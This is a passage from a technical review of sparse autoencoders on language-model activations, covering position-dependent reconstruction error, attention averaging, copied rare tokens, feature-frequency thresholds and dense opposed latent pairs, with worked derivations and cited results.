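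Only about 50 latents respond strongly to position. Each is active over a range of positions and peaks in the middle of that range, and the ranges overlap. There are fewer of these latents than positions, probably because neighbouring position vectors are so similar that a separate latent for each would mostly duplicate its neighbours, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

Beyond position 128, the reconstruction error is larger than that of a random vector of about the right length. GPT-2 has position vectors for these later positions, but the SAE was not trained on them and has no latents for them, so the reconstruction omits the token's true position. These vectors also overlap with directions the dictionary does contain, so latents activate when they should not and add content that was not in the original. Some positional latents activate as if the token were much earlier in the text.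 One latent that normally marks arrows such as "->" also activates on the word fragment "leep" when it appears late in a context.

This failure should not carry over to rotary models in the same form, because they never add an unfamiliar position vector to the residual stream. SAEs trained on Pythia do not seem to break down in this way. Even within GPT-2 small, the residual stream at later layers is about ten times as large as at layer 0, so the position vector makes up only a small part of what those SAEs reconstruct. (Latents that track position do turn up at later layers, some of them active on a large share of tokens.)

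The discussion above concerns the residual stream. The outputs of GPT-2's first attention layer are an intermediate case, because the value vectors contain the position vectors but the heads average them. An SAE trained on short sequences would receive unfamiliar averages on longer ones, but these would differ less from the averages in training than the new position vectors differ from the old ones. The SAE would therefore probably break down in the same way, but less severely. In a rotary model, the only remaining effect is that attention outputs change gradually as the context grows.

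### Error by position in Gemma 2

Lieberum and colleagues plotted that change for Gemma 2 9B, which uses rotary position embeddings. Using middle-layer SAEs with about 131,000 latents, they measured the reconstruction error at each position of 1,024-token sequences, excluding special tokens. At all three sites, the error rises quickly from near zero over the first few tokens.

After that, the sites differ. The error for the SAE on $z$ keeps rising with position but is essentially flat after about 100 tokens. The error for MLP outputs peaks near the tenth token and then declines slightly. The residual-stream error rises throughout and levels off more gradually. Curves for other layers, dictionary sizes and sparsity settings, and for Gemma 2 2B, looked similar.

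Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that attention is most useful for tracking long-range dependencies, which matter most when there is a lot of earlier text, while MLP layers do much local processing, such as recognising short word sequences. This fits the difference between the two sites, but it fits the flat part of the attention curve less well, since long-range dependencies should keep accumulating past the hundredth token. A simpler explanation for the first few tokens is that the first word of a text can attend only to itself and to the marker that opens the sequence, so its attention output has few possible values. Each further token multiplies the possible combinations.

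The curve also does not adjust for the size of the activations at each position. Lieberum and colleagues divide all activations at a site by a single constant, so they plot squared error rather than the share of each output that the SAE misses. Suppose the output has a squared length of 0.5 at position 10 and 1 at position 500, and the SAE misses 20% of both. The curve would double from 0.1 to 0.2 even though the SAE missed the same share at each position. If the outputs instead got smaller at later positions, the curve could stay flat while the SAE missed a growing share of them.

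Measurements of delta loss by position were too noisy to conclude much from. There are signs that delta loss is also slightly lower for the first few tokens, mainly for residual-stream SAEs.

Gao and colleagues also found that later tokens in the residual stream were harder to reconstruct, and hypothesised that the residual stream contains more features at those positions. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *Priors in Time*, where they estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations, roughly the number of independent ways in which the vectors at a given position vary from text to text. This dimension rose steadily with position in both language models they examined, but stayed nearly constant in an artificial signal whose statistics do not change over time. If the number of features grows while the number of active latents stays the same, the SAE has to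 leave more out.

Gao and colleagues found that the residual stream vector at the first token position usually has a norm more than ten times larger than those at other positions, and that SAEs reconstruct it very well in relative terms. Yet at the layers with these large vectors, replacing the first position's vector with its reconstruction harmed the model's predictions more than doing so at other positions. Later tokens often attend to the first one when no other token is more relevant, so a relatively small error there can affect all of them.

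A few such extreme vectors can also dominate an average FVU. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE at layer 18 had an FVU of 0.15 over all tokens and 0.28 without the 0.8% of tokens with extreme activations. At layer 7, removing a similar share lowered the FVU from 1.10 to 0.21. Lieberum and colleagues avoid the most obvious case by excluding the opening marker.

### What averaging does to the output

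There is a simple argument for expecting attention outputs to get harder to reconstruct as the context grows. Suppose a head attends evenly to $n$ tokens, and their value vectors all have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, at right angles to one another. The output is the average

$$z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i, \qquad \lVert z\rVert^2 = n\cdot\frac{1}{n^2} = \frac{1}{n}$$

Now give the SAE a perfect dictionary, with one latent for each value vector. Each active latent recovers $1/n^2$ of squared length, so $k$ of them recover $k/n^2$, which is a share $k/n$ of the total. The absolute error is what remains:

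$$\lVert \varepsilon\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

With 20 active latents, this gives:

| Tokens attended to | Squared length of output | Share recovered | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 100% | 0 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 50% | 0.0125 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 20% | 0.0080 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 2% | 0.0010 |

An L0 penalty makes this worse. Activating another latent reduces the squared error by $1/n^2$, so it lowers the training loss only when $n$ is below $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. At $\lambda = 0.0001$, activating any latent raises the loss once the head attends to more than 100 tokens, so the SAE omits the entire output even though its dictionary is perfect. A joint SAE on $z$ also divides its active latents among all the heads in a layer, so a single head would rarely get 20.

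The squared error in this model peaks at $n = 2k$ and then falls, because the output shrinks faster than the missed share grows. The error at 1,000 tokens is about an eighth of the error at 100. The measured curve for Gemma 2 9B is flat over that range, so the layer as a whole does not behave like a head that attends evenly to tokens with unrelated values.

Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, observed this shrinking in the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B, before the output matrix. For each sequence length $N$, they computed the standard deviation of one fixed component of the output across 100 sequences. With random tokens and no positional encoding, it fell roughly as $N^{-0.5}$, so the variance fell as $1/N$, as the argument predicts. With real sentences and the usual positional encoding, the argument's conditions no longer hold, but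 the standard deviation still clearly declined. An SAE's FVU divides its error by this kind of variance, so the same error would give a higher FVU in longer contexts.

However, first-layer heads read token embeddings directly, while the Gemma curve comes from a middle layer. Heads in later layers might escape the problem, mainly because they rarely attend evenly. With general weights $a_i$ and the same unrelated values, the output's squared length is $\sum a_i^2$, which the largest weights dominate. If a head puts half of its attention on one token and spreads the other half evenly over 99 more, the main token contributes 0.25 to the squared length and the other 99 together contribute about 0.0025. A single latent then recovers about 99% of the squared length.

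Values in a real text also share a part that does not average out. In a French legal document, for example, the tokens have the same language, subject and register. Suppose a common direction accounts for 20% of each value's squared length and the rest is unrelated across tokens. The average over 100 tokens then has a squared length of 0.2 + 0.8/100 = 0.208, and one latent for the common direction recovers 96% of it. Once a head attends to more tokens than its output has dimensions, the values also have to overlap, so one latent can cover part of what several of them contribute.

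In these cases, the total error can stay flat even though the SAE misses diffuse content. In the head that spreads half of its attention over 99 tokens, the 1% error contains everything the head took from those tokens. If a later layer amplifies that part, for instance to determine what a document is about, the loss could have a disproportionately large effect. In the French document, the single latent keeps what the tokens have in common but drops what distinguishes them. So I expect long contexts to change which content the SAE misses more than how much of the squared length it misses.

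### Beyond 1,024 tokens

Lieberum and colleagues evaluated only up to 1,024 tokens, the length of their training sequences. Llama 3.1 models accept about 128,000 tokens, so these tests cover less than a hundredth of that length.

Llama Scope comes closest to testing these SAE suites on long contexts. It trained SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024-token documents and then ran them on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens each. Over the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active latents had risen from 50 to 55. Reconstruction quality had stopped declining by about the end of the documents. Some of the decline may come from the text rather than the length, because the long documents came from a different collection than the training data. The SAEs for this rotary model therefore do not break down as the layer-0 SAE in GPT-2 does,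 even at eight times the length they were trained on.

He and colleagues trained SAEs at several sites and do not say in their text which one these figures describe. No published test appears to isolate the reconstruction of attention outputs beyond 1,024 tokens. An informative test would report FVU by position, separately for each head's slice of $z$, so that results for heads that attend to one or two tokens do not mask results for heads that spread their attention widely. Context length also matters if the attention patterns themselves come from sparse features.

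### Methods that use the context

An ordinary SAE encodes each token separately, so a property of a whole passage, such as its language, requires an active latent at every token, and the sparsity penalty counts that latent each time. Lubana and colleagues note that the training objective is a sum over tokens, which assumes that latents at different positions are independent and that the number of latents needed has the same distribution at every position.

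Neither assumption holds for the activations, because their intrinsic dimension grows with position and a combination of the previous 500 activations explains up to 80% of the variance of the current one. Some of this overlap is expected by chance, because 500 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B would explain about 22% of a random vector's variance. But most of it reflects real similarity between tokens in the same text.

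Their alternative, temporal feature analysis, splits each activation into a part predicted from earlier tokens and a new part:

$$x_t \approx D\,z_{p,t} + D\,z_{n,t}$$

A learned attention layer computes the code $z_{p,t}$ from the codes of earlier tokens, using the current token as the query. An ordinary sparse encoder then encodes what is left as $z_{n,t}$. Only $z_{n,t}$ has to be sparse.

At a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, this method barely reduced the error compared with a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the number of active latents per batch instead of per token. Normalised error fell from 0.152 to 0.139 on stories, stayed at 0.139 on web text and rose from 0.149 to 0.152 on code. This is a weak result for a method that can use any number of units for the predicted part.

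The codes differ more in what they represent. Lubana and colleagues separated the slowly changing part of the activations from the quickly changing part and compared both with the codes, using a similarity score between 0 and 1. The predicted code scored 0.75 with the slow part. Ordinary SAE codes scored 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow part and 0.54 with the fast part. In another test, the input was a 500-token random walk on a small graph of words, and the model had to infer from the text alone which words were neighbours. The predicted code reproduced the graph's layout clearly, while ordinary SAE codes did so only partially. Replacing one word's predicted code with another's changed the model's next-token predictions as the graph would suggest for four of nine words, and none of the other codes allowed this.

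Slowly changing contextual information can be hard to find in an SAE's latents even when the SAE's reconstruction error is no larger than that of a method built to capture this information. The vector still contains the information, but it is spread across many changing latents. The other method is also limited, since its predicted part no longer dominated at a layer about 80% of the way through a Llama model, possibly because late layers discard context that is no longer useful.

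*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes a related approach and learns a separate timescale for each latent. At layer 8 of Pythia-160M, lengthening the training sequences from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median persistence coefficient only from 0.12 to 0.15. The 95th percentile rose somewhat more, from 0.39 to 0.50. Within that range, longer contexts did not produce many new slow features.

In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained SAEs on the mean residual-stream vector of each turn in a conversation, using Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. As in the evenly attending head, averaging shrinks the details of single tokens and keeps what the tokens share, but here that is useful. They also trained a nested SAE, in which half of the latents must reconstruct the turn average and all of them together must reconstruct single tokens.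 The errors below are relative to squared length, so they are not comparable with FVU.

| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The nested SAE captures both single tokens and turn averages, with little added error on single tokens, so much of the per-token SAE's error on averages comes from its training objective rather than a shortage of latents. On single tokens, the turn-averaged SAE has a larger error than if it had output zero.

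Der and colleagues then asked a language model to compare the lists of features that each SAE found in a turn. The turn-averaged list captured the turn's general character, and the model judged it the more complete description in 87.9% of pairwise comparisons. But averaging lost details that identify a turn. When the model had to pick the right text from ten candidates, it was correct 95.0% of the time with the best per-token list and 73.9% of the time with the turn-averaged list.

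The method also extends to documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times the average training length. For a financial document of 26,920 tokens, the turn-averaged feature list included macroeconomics, while the per-token list did not. This comparison covers only features in selected examples and doesn't measure how reconstruction error changes at that length.

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) applied the idea to ordinary text by averaging layer-21 activations of Qwen3.5-9B over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. In a random sample of the chunk-level SAE's latents, 34.8% represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2% for a BatchTopK SAE trained on single tokens. When the usual cue words were removed, the chunk-level SAE still detected 66% of the passages in which a writer abandons one line of reasoning for another, while the two token-level SAEs tested each detected less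 than 5%.

A second version predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk instead of reconstructing its own. In a test of finding another passage from the same document with few words in common, it ranked the right passage in its top five in 77.0% of cases, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE. However, the model processes each chunk separately and restarts the position count each time. The features can describe a passage of up to 512 tokens, but they contain nothing that long-range attention would have carried over from earlier chunks.

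The experiments described here did not apply these methods to attention outputs, although the temporal method looks well suited to the heads that ordinary SAEs should handle worst. For a head that attends evenly to all tokens so far, each output is almost a copy of the previous one:

$$z_t = \left(1 - \frac{1}{t}\right) z_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t}\,v_t$$

At position 100, if the values are unrelated, the previous token's output accounts for 99% of the squared length of the new output. Twenty latents would recover only 20% of the new output, while a predictor that could use the previous one could recover nearly all of it. The resulting description would contain little information about which tokens contributed, but it would keep the diffuse part of the output out of the error.

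## Rare tokens and copied content

A head that puts nearly all its attention on one token avoids the averaging problem, because its output is close to a single value vector. But that vector can come from any token in the vocabulary, and a dictionary of a few tens of thousands of latents has trouble covering them all. The clearest example is induction heads, which copy the token that followed a sequence the last time it appeared.

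### One circuit, many latents

Suppose an induction head attends entirely to one earlier position, where the token is $w$. Leaving out whatever earlier layers have added there, the head's slice of $z$ is

$$z_t^h = W_V\, e_w$$

where $e_w$ is the token's embedding. The same matrix handles every token. With 64 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,000, the head can produce 50,000 different points in a 64-dimensional space, and later matrices turn each point into a higher probability for the matching token. The model has no separate component for copying "board".

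An SAE could reconstruct these outputs exactly from their coordinates with 128 latents, for 64 directions and their opposites, since latent activations can't be negative. But about 64 of these latents would be active at once, while the SAE on the two-layer model from the first section had about 12 active latents per token for the whole layer. With one latent per copied token, only one would be active at a time, but full coverage would take 50,000 latents. The sparsity penalty pushes training towards this second description, but the dictionary is far too small to give every token in the vocabulary its own latent.

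### The "board" latent and its relatives

Kissane and colleagues tested the specificity of that two-layer model's "board" latent. They wrote a simple rule that marks a token whenever "board" followed an earlier occurrence of it, and compared the marks with the latent's activations. Nearly all strong activations fell on marked tokens, but many weak ones did not. The researchers offer three possible explanations for the unmarked weak activations: the rule misses looser cases of the same pattern, overlapping directions interfere with one another, and features without their own latent may show up as mixtures of existing latents.

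They also ruled out two simpler readings. On random repeated text, the latent was inactive except where "board" was due to be repeated, so it isn't a general induction latent. Nor does it activate whenever the model predicts "board". It was inactive after a sentence about fingernails on a "chalk", where the model confidently predicts "board" without any repetition, but it activated when they added an earlier "chalkboard". Removing the latent mostly hurt predictions where "board" really came next, which accounted for 82% of the added loss.

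In a million tokens, the rule marked 68 places where the latent did not activate. The researchers read all 68 and judged that "board" was clearly the wrong prediction in each, often because the text contained a stronger repetition pointing to another token. In one piece of code, for example, an opening bracket and quotation mark preceded "board" once and "on" in the lines that followed. These misses therefore reflect the crudeness of the rule more than a fault in the latent. (The count alone does not give a miss rate, which would also need the number of places that the rule marked.)

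Where the dictionary has a latent for a copied token, the latent works well. To count these latents, Kissane and colleagues first found 586 candidates that owed at least 60% of their decoder weight to the model's main induction head. For each candidate, they checked 200 texts containing the token whose probability the latent raised most. A latent passed if it usually activated before repeats of the pattern and not before the pattern's first occurrence. Of the 586 candidates, 450 passed, compared with 3 of 500 latents that had little to do with the head.

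That is about 1% of a vocabulary of 50,000. The true coverage is probably somewhat higher, because the search skipped latents that draw on several heads, and one latent can serve several similar tokens. Kissane and colleagues call the method a crude proof of concept. Even if the search missed nine in ten latents, more than 90% of the vocabulary would have no induction latent of its own.

Copying also takes forms other than induction. In GPT-2 Small, the same researchers found latents that mark when a particular token repeats, and others in late layers that raise the probability of a particular name from earlier in the text. Five such families, each with one latent per token, would need 250,000 latents, about ten times the size of most of their GPT-2 dictionaries. They warn that larger models may need extremely wide SAEs for this reason.

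### How often a feature must occur

Which tokens get the few hundred latents? Suppose feature $i$ is active on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens and, when active, a latent for it removes $a_i^2$ of squared error. With the L0 penalty, the latent lowers the average training loss by

$$g_i = p_i\,(a_i^2 - \lambda)$$

With enough latents for every feature, even a very rare feature would be worth a latent as long as $a_i^2 > \lambda$. With only $M$ latents, the best choice is the $M$ features with the largest $g_i$. Suppose a head copies a particular token once in 50,000 tokens, and a latent for it would remove 0.5 of squared error each time. Ignoring the penalty, that latent reduces the average squared error by 0.00001 per training token. A latent for a faint feature that is active on one token in 100 and removes 0.01 each time reduces it by 0.0001, ten times as much, so the faint feature gets the latent.

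A feature's strength can make up for its rarity, since $g_i$ depends on both. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) used artificial data in which some features were active 2% of the time at a typical strength of 1.0, and others 20% of the time at a strength of 0.2. The rare features contribute about 0.02 of squared length per sample and the common ones 0.008, and the paper predicts that the rare, strong features will dominate selection in a BatchTopK SAE. Copied tokens may benefit from this, because a head that attends to a single token produces a comparatively long output, but most tokens in a vocabulary appear far less than 2% of the time.

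The best-known measurement of the frequency threshold comes from the residual stream. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), looked for a latent specific to each concept, and counted how often its name occurred in text like the SAEs' training data. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents.

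| Latents | Share dead | Live latents | Frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | Slightly below 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | Slightly below 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | Slightly below 1 in 12 million |

The three curves nearly coincided when rescaled by the number of live latents. Templeton and colleagues conclude that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to capture a concept found once in a billion tokens. They suggest the pattern may come from Zipf's law, by which the $n$th most common item is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one.

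We can try this rule on the induction latents, although nobody has checked it on attention outputs. Kissane and colleagues put the induction family at 5% of live latents, which implies roughly 10,000 live latents and a threshold of about once in 10,000 tokens. If 50,000 tokens follow Zipf's law exactly, the token of rank $r$ has a frequency of about $1/(11.4\,r)$, so only the 880 or so most common tokens occur that often. Tokens are copied less often than they occur, so under this rule there should be several hundred induction latents at most, which is about what they found. This is only an order-of-magnitude check, and the tokens with latents need not be the most common ones, since the model can often predict "the" from grammar alone and copying probably helps more with "board".

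Later work broadly supports the rule but complicates it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents, enough for one per feature. When all features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them. When frequencies varied, it and every other type of SAE tested recovered only the most frequent. Limited dictionary size is therefore only part of the explanation, since a rare feature also gives the SAE few examples to learn from. The same thing happens with images. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), an SAE trained on bird photographs had no usable latent for purple underparts, which very few of the photographs showed.

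*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined latents in residual-stream SAEs that respond to a single word. About two thirds of them responded to tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 by frequency, 2.5 times the baseline share. Tokens beyond rank 10,000 make up 80% of a 50,000-token vocabulary but account for at most a third of these latents. The most common words did not dominate either, perhaps because they appear in so many contexts that several narrower latents divide them up. The number of single-token latents depends heavily on how they are defined. GPT-2 Small had 364 under the main criteria and 7,171 under looser ones that also admitted word fragments. The count of 450 induction latents is probably just as sensitive to the definition used.

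Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether frequency in the model's training data or in the SAE's is what matters, because the two were so similar. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) offers some evidence that the SAE's data matters. SAEs trained further on selected physics text had latents for more of the rare physics tokens than SAEs trained further on general web text. So some rare features are missing because the SAE saw too few examples of them, even though the model represents them.

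The usual tests for dead latents can also miscount working latents for rare features as dead. Wang and colleagues, like Templeton and colleagues, call a latent dead if it never activates over ten million tokens. A latent for something that occurs once in 20 million tokens would fail that test about 61% of the time, even if it worked perfectly. Kissane and colleagues used only 100,000 inputs, a test that a latent for a once-in-a-million event would fail about 90% of the time. When training on the two-layer model and GPT-2 Small, they also periodically reset latents that activated extremely rarely, so a latent for a rare token could be reset before it was well trained.

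### Performance by type of text

If frequency in the training data determines what a dictionary contains, an SAE should do worse on text unlike that data. Lieberum and colleagues tested their Gemma 2 SAEs on eight parts of the Pile, including Wikipedia, court opinions, scientific papers, computer code and web discussions. The SAEs did worst on the multilingual Europarl, possibly because their training text was mostly English. They did best on the mathematics problems, which Lieberum and colleagues think may be easy because they are formulaic.

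Both conjectures fit the frequency argument. A word that is common in Finnish parliamentary debates can still occur less than once in 131,000 tokens of mostly English text, roughly the threshold for the dictionaries used with the 9B model. The mathematics problems reuse ten digits, a few symbols and a small stock of phrases, so a small set of latents is enough for a head that copies from them.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate copying. It includes the MLP and residual-stream SAEs as well as those on $z$, and the text types differ in more than token frequency. The model may depend more on a given layer in one language than in another, which would change the delta loss even at equal reconstruction error. A cleaner test would compare English passages that repeat common words with English passages that repeat rare ones.

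### When a head copies a rare token

When a head copies a token that has no latent of its own, the copied content can end up entirely in the error, or a broader latent can capture part of it. Suppose a head copies a rare surname, its output has length 1, and the dictionary has a latent for surnames in general whose direction has a cosine of 0.6 with that output. The best reconstruction along this direction recovers 0.36 of the squared length and leaves the other 0.64 in the error. Later layers then receive the information that a surname comes next, but not the part that identifies the surname.

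If the model gave the right surname a probability of 0.9 and the reconstruction spreads that probability evenly over ten surnames, including the right one, the loss on that token rises by $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. If this happens once in 1,000 tokens, the average loss rises by only 0.0023, so the delta loss could look good even if the reconstruction fails on nearly every rare name that the layer copies. Other layers often copy the same token too, which would hide some of the damage when only one layer's output is replaced.

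A combination of broader latents can sometimes represent something that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Their largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list all of them, and some of the others may be represented by such combinations. But each extra latent adds to the sparsity penalty, and combinations make single latents harder to interpret.

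The effect of deleting a single latent also varies between SAEs. Cho and colleagues deleted single-token latents and measured how far the token fell in the model's ranking of next tokens. With SAEs from Llama Scope, the token's rank ended up within a factor of two of the original in 96 to 98% of cases, so other parts of the representation made up for the loss. The deletions did more lasting damage with two other families of SAEs. These tests remove latents that exist, so they are only indirect evidence of the effect a missing latent might have.

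No published study seems to measure how an attention SAE's reconstruction error varies with token frequency. The closest measurement is from the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) ran single tokens through the model, each preceded only by the opening marker. At layers 5, 8 and 11, the SAE's error was lower for tokens that are more frequent in web text. The trend was weaker for pairs of tokens, possibly because many of the pairs are made up of common single tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm describe common tokens as each having their own latent and less common ones as sharing latents with tokens of similar meaning, which matches the surname example.

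For attention outputs, the relevant frequency is that of the copied token, which is usually not the current one. When "Dr. Okonkwo" is repeated, an induction head produces its output at "Dr.", a common token, but copies "Okonkwo", a rare one. Sorting errors by the current token would therefore miss the effect. A better test would be to find the positions where an induction head puts most of its attention on one token, sort them by that token's frequency, and measure the error in that head's slice of $z$.

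The same distinction affects a possible remedy. Dooms and Wilhelm gave an SAE a table of learned vectors, one per vocabulary token, and added the current token's vector to each reconstruction. On layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, this gave the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active latents. A table for attention outputs would have to add the vectors of the attended tokens, weighted by the attention pattern. That could cover rare tokens as well as common ones without using any latents, but the SAE would need the attention pattern as an extra input and would not explain that pattern.

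One test on attention outputs shows copying go wrong, though with common names. Kissane and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sentences in which John and Mary go out and John gives a drink to someone, so the correct next word is "Mary". They replaced one layer's output at a time with its SAE reconstruction. At layers 1 to 6, the model preferred the correct name over the wrong one about as strongly as before. At layers 0, 7 and 8, the preference dropped noticeably. In the later layers, where heads copy the name into the prediction, the preference increased, but the model's predictions as a whole also changed a good deal. Some heads in these layers normally suppress names that have already appeared, and Kissane and colleagues suspect that the SAEs lack latents for them. They did not test this, but if they are right, the reconstruction errors in these layers include signals against copying as well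 as copied content.

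## Signals that are active on almost every token

Copied rare tokens often have no latent because such a latent would almost never activate. A signal present on nearly every token has the opposite problem, because its latent would activate almost all the time and the sparsity penalty would increase the training loss each time.

### What a dense signal costs

With the L0 penalty, a latent lowers the loss on a token only if it removes more squared error than the penalty $\lambda$. Suppose 50 orthogonal directions are present on every token, each with 0.4% of the variance, and $\lambda$ equals 0.5% of the variance. Activating a latent for any one of these directions would remove 0.4% but add a penalty of 0.5%, so all 50 latents stay off. The reconstruction then misses 20% of the variance, even if the dictionary contains all 50 directions.

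A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but it limits how many latents can be active on each token. If the limit is 64, the 50 dense signals would take up 50 of them and leave 14 for everything that distinguishes one token from another.

The example assumes that each signal is equally strong on every token. If its strength is instead normally distributed around zero with the same variance, a perfect encoder would represent the signal only on the roughly 26% of tokens where it is furthest from zero. Those tokens account for 74% of the signal's variance. The SAE would miss about 5% of the total variance instead of 20%, and the 50 signals would take up about 13 active latents per token.

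Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive this cut-off formally. They treat the encoder as a single step of a standard algorithm for sparse coding and show that an L0 penalty on non-negative activations leads exactly to the JumpReLU function, with a threshold of $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. (Their loss halves the squared error. Without the half, the threshold is $\sqrt{\lambda}$, which matches the rule above.)

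The L0 penalty doesn't rule out dense latents, however. As Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, its average over the training data depends only on the sum of the latents' activation frequencies $p_i$:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0 = \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i$$

One latent that is active on half of all tokens uses as much of the sparsity budget as 50 latents that are each active on 1%. A dense signal therefore gets a latent only if it is strong enough, and otherwise ends up in the reconstruction error.

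### Why dense latents come in opposed pairs

Latent activations can't be negative. Suppose a signal along direction $d$ is usually close to zero but is sometimes +1 or −1. A latent with direction $d$ can reconstruct the positive cases but has to stay off in the negative ones, leaving the whole signal in the error, so the SAE needs a second latent with direction $-d$. The decoder's bias could shift the range so that one latent covers both signs, but that latent would then have to activate on all the tokens where the signal is near zero.

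Among the ten densest latents of their GPT-2 small SAEs, Gao and colleagues found pairs whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity close to −1. The less dense latent in each pair always seemed uninterpretable. The two densest latents were the same in every SAE. One was active on about 40% of tokens and activated more strongly later in the context, while the other was active on about 35% and activated more strongly earlier.

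In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) measured this pairing by comparing each latent with every other latent. For each pair, they multiplied the cosine similarity of the encoder directions by that of the decoder directions, and they scored each latent by its highest product. The score is close to 1 when two latents have nearly opposite encoder directions and nearly opposite decoder directions. Duplicate latents would score just as high, but the researchers found none. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern appeared in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and in Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small.

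One remedy is to allow negative activations. Zhu and colleagues' AbsTopK SAE keeps the latents with the largest absolute values, whatever their sign. In their example, one latent is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". They report that it reconstructs better than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on four language models. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the change as effectively doubling the dictionary's capacity without adding parameters.

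Replacing two opposed latents with a single signed latent saves a dictionary entry but does little to reduce the number of active latents. Opposed latents never need to activate on the same token, so the signed latent would be active about as often as the two together. A dense signal that was too weak to justify the sparsity penalty would therefore still be too weak.

### Whether dense latents represent anything

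Latents that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens are common, and their activations are often hard to interpret. These latents could be a by-product of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this on the residual stream at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents reappeared in the new SAE. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

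This is good evidence that something in the activations causes dense latents, but weaker evidence that each latent represents a feature. The control matched the number of latents but not their variance, so the test can't distinguish a meaningful dense signal from a subspace that just has high variance on most tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

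The directions of individual dense latents may also be partly arbitrary. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop version of the paper, reports that SAEs with different random starting points learn the same dense subspace but different latents within it. This is expected given the sparsity penalty. If two signals are both present on every token, the SAE needs about two active latents to represent them whichever axes it uses, so the penalty does little to steer it toward the model's own axes.

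Sun, Stolfo and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream into six classes:

| Class | What the latents track | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or context | Sentence and paragraph before layer 10, context throughout |
| Context-binding | A topic or entity that differs from text to text | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on token scores | Mostly the last layers |
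| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Last layer |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
| PCA | The direction in which activations vary most | One opposed pair, found consistently |

Context-binding latents stay active over long stretches of text, and which latent of a pair is active often changes when the topic does. One pair at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

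The researchers tested whether these latents influence the model by pushing its activations towards one latent of a pair or the other while it continued a text. A second language model then judged which latent's earlier passages the continuation resembled. For the 11 best pairs, 2% to 5% of the judgements were "unclear" when the passages came from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. This suggests that the directions work like a register that holds different content in each text, though they might instead represent some general property that nobody has named.

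Nullspace latents affect how confident the model is. The model's last matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token, and some directions in the stream barely change those scores. A larger component in these directions still makes the predictions less certain, because the normalisation step before the matrix scales down everything else. Removing one pair of these latents made the predictions more certain, and the effect shrank substantially when the normalisation was held fixed. A reconstruction that omits this signal could therefore leave the ranking of next tokens nearly unchanged but make the model overconfident.

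At the last layer, 21 of the dense latents are alphabet latents. That is a fifth of the total, which implies about 105 dense latents at that layer. Each is active on more than 10% of tokens, so an average token activates at least ten of them. The dense latents' share of the dictionary is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. They span one subspace in layers 0 to 4, another in layers 10 to 22, and a third at the end. Together, the six classes cover less than half of the dense latents.

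### What this implies for attention outputs

All of these results are from the residual stream, so a dense signal could originate in the embeddings or in any earlier layer. Two of the classes must involve attention, because they depend on the topic of earlier text or the distance from the last paragraph break, and an attention layer has to bring that information from earlier positions. Meaningful-word latents don't have to involve attention, because the token alone is often enough to identify a noun.

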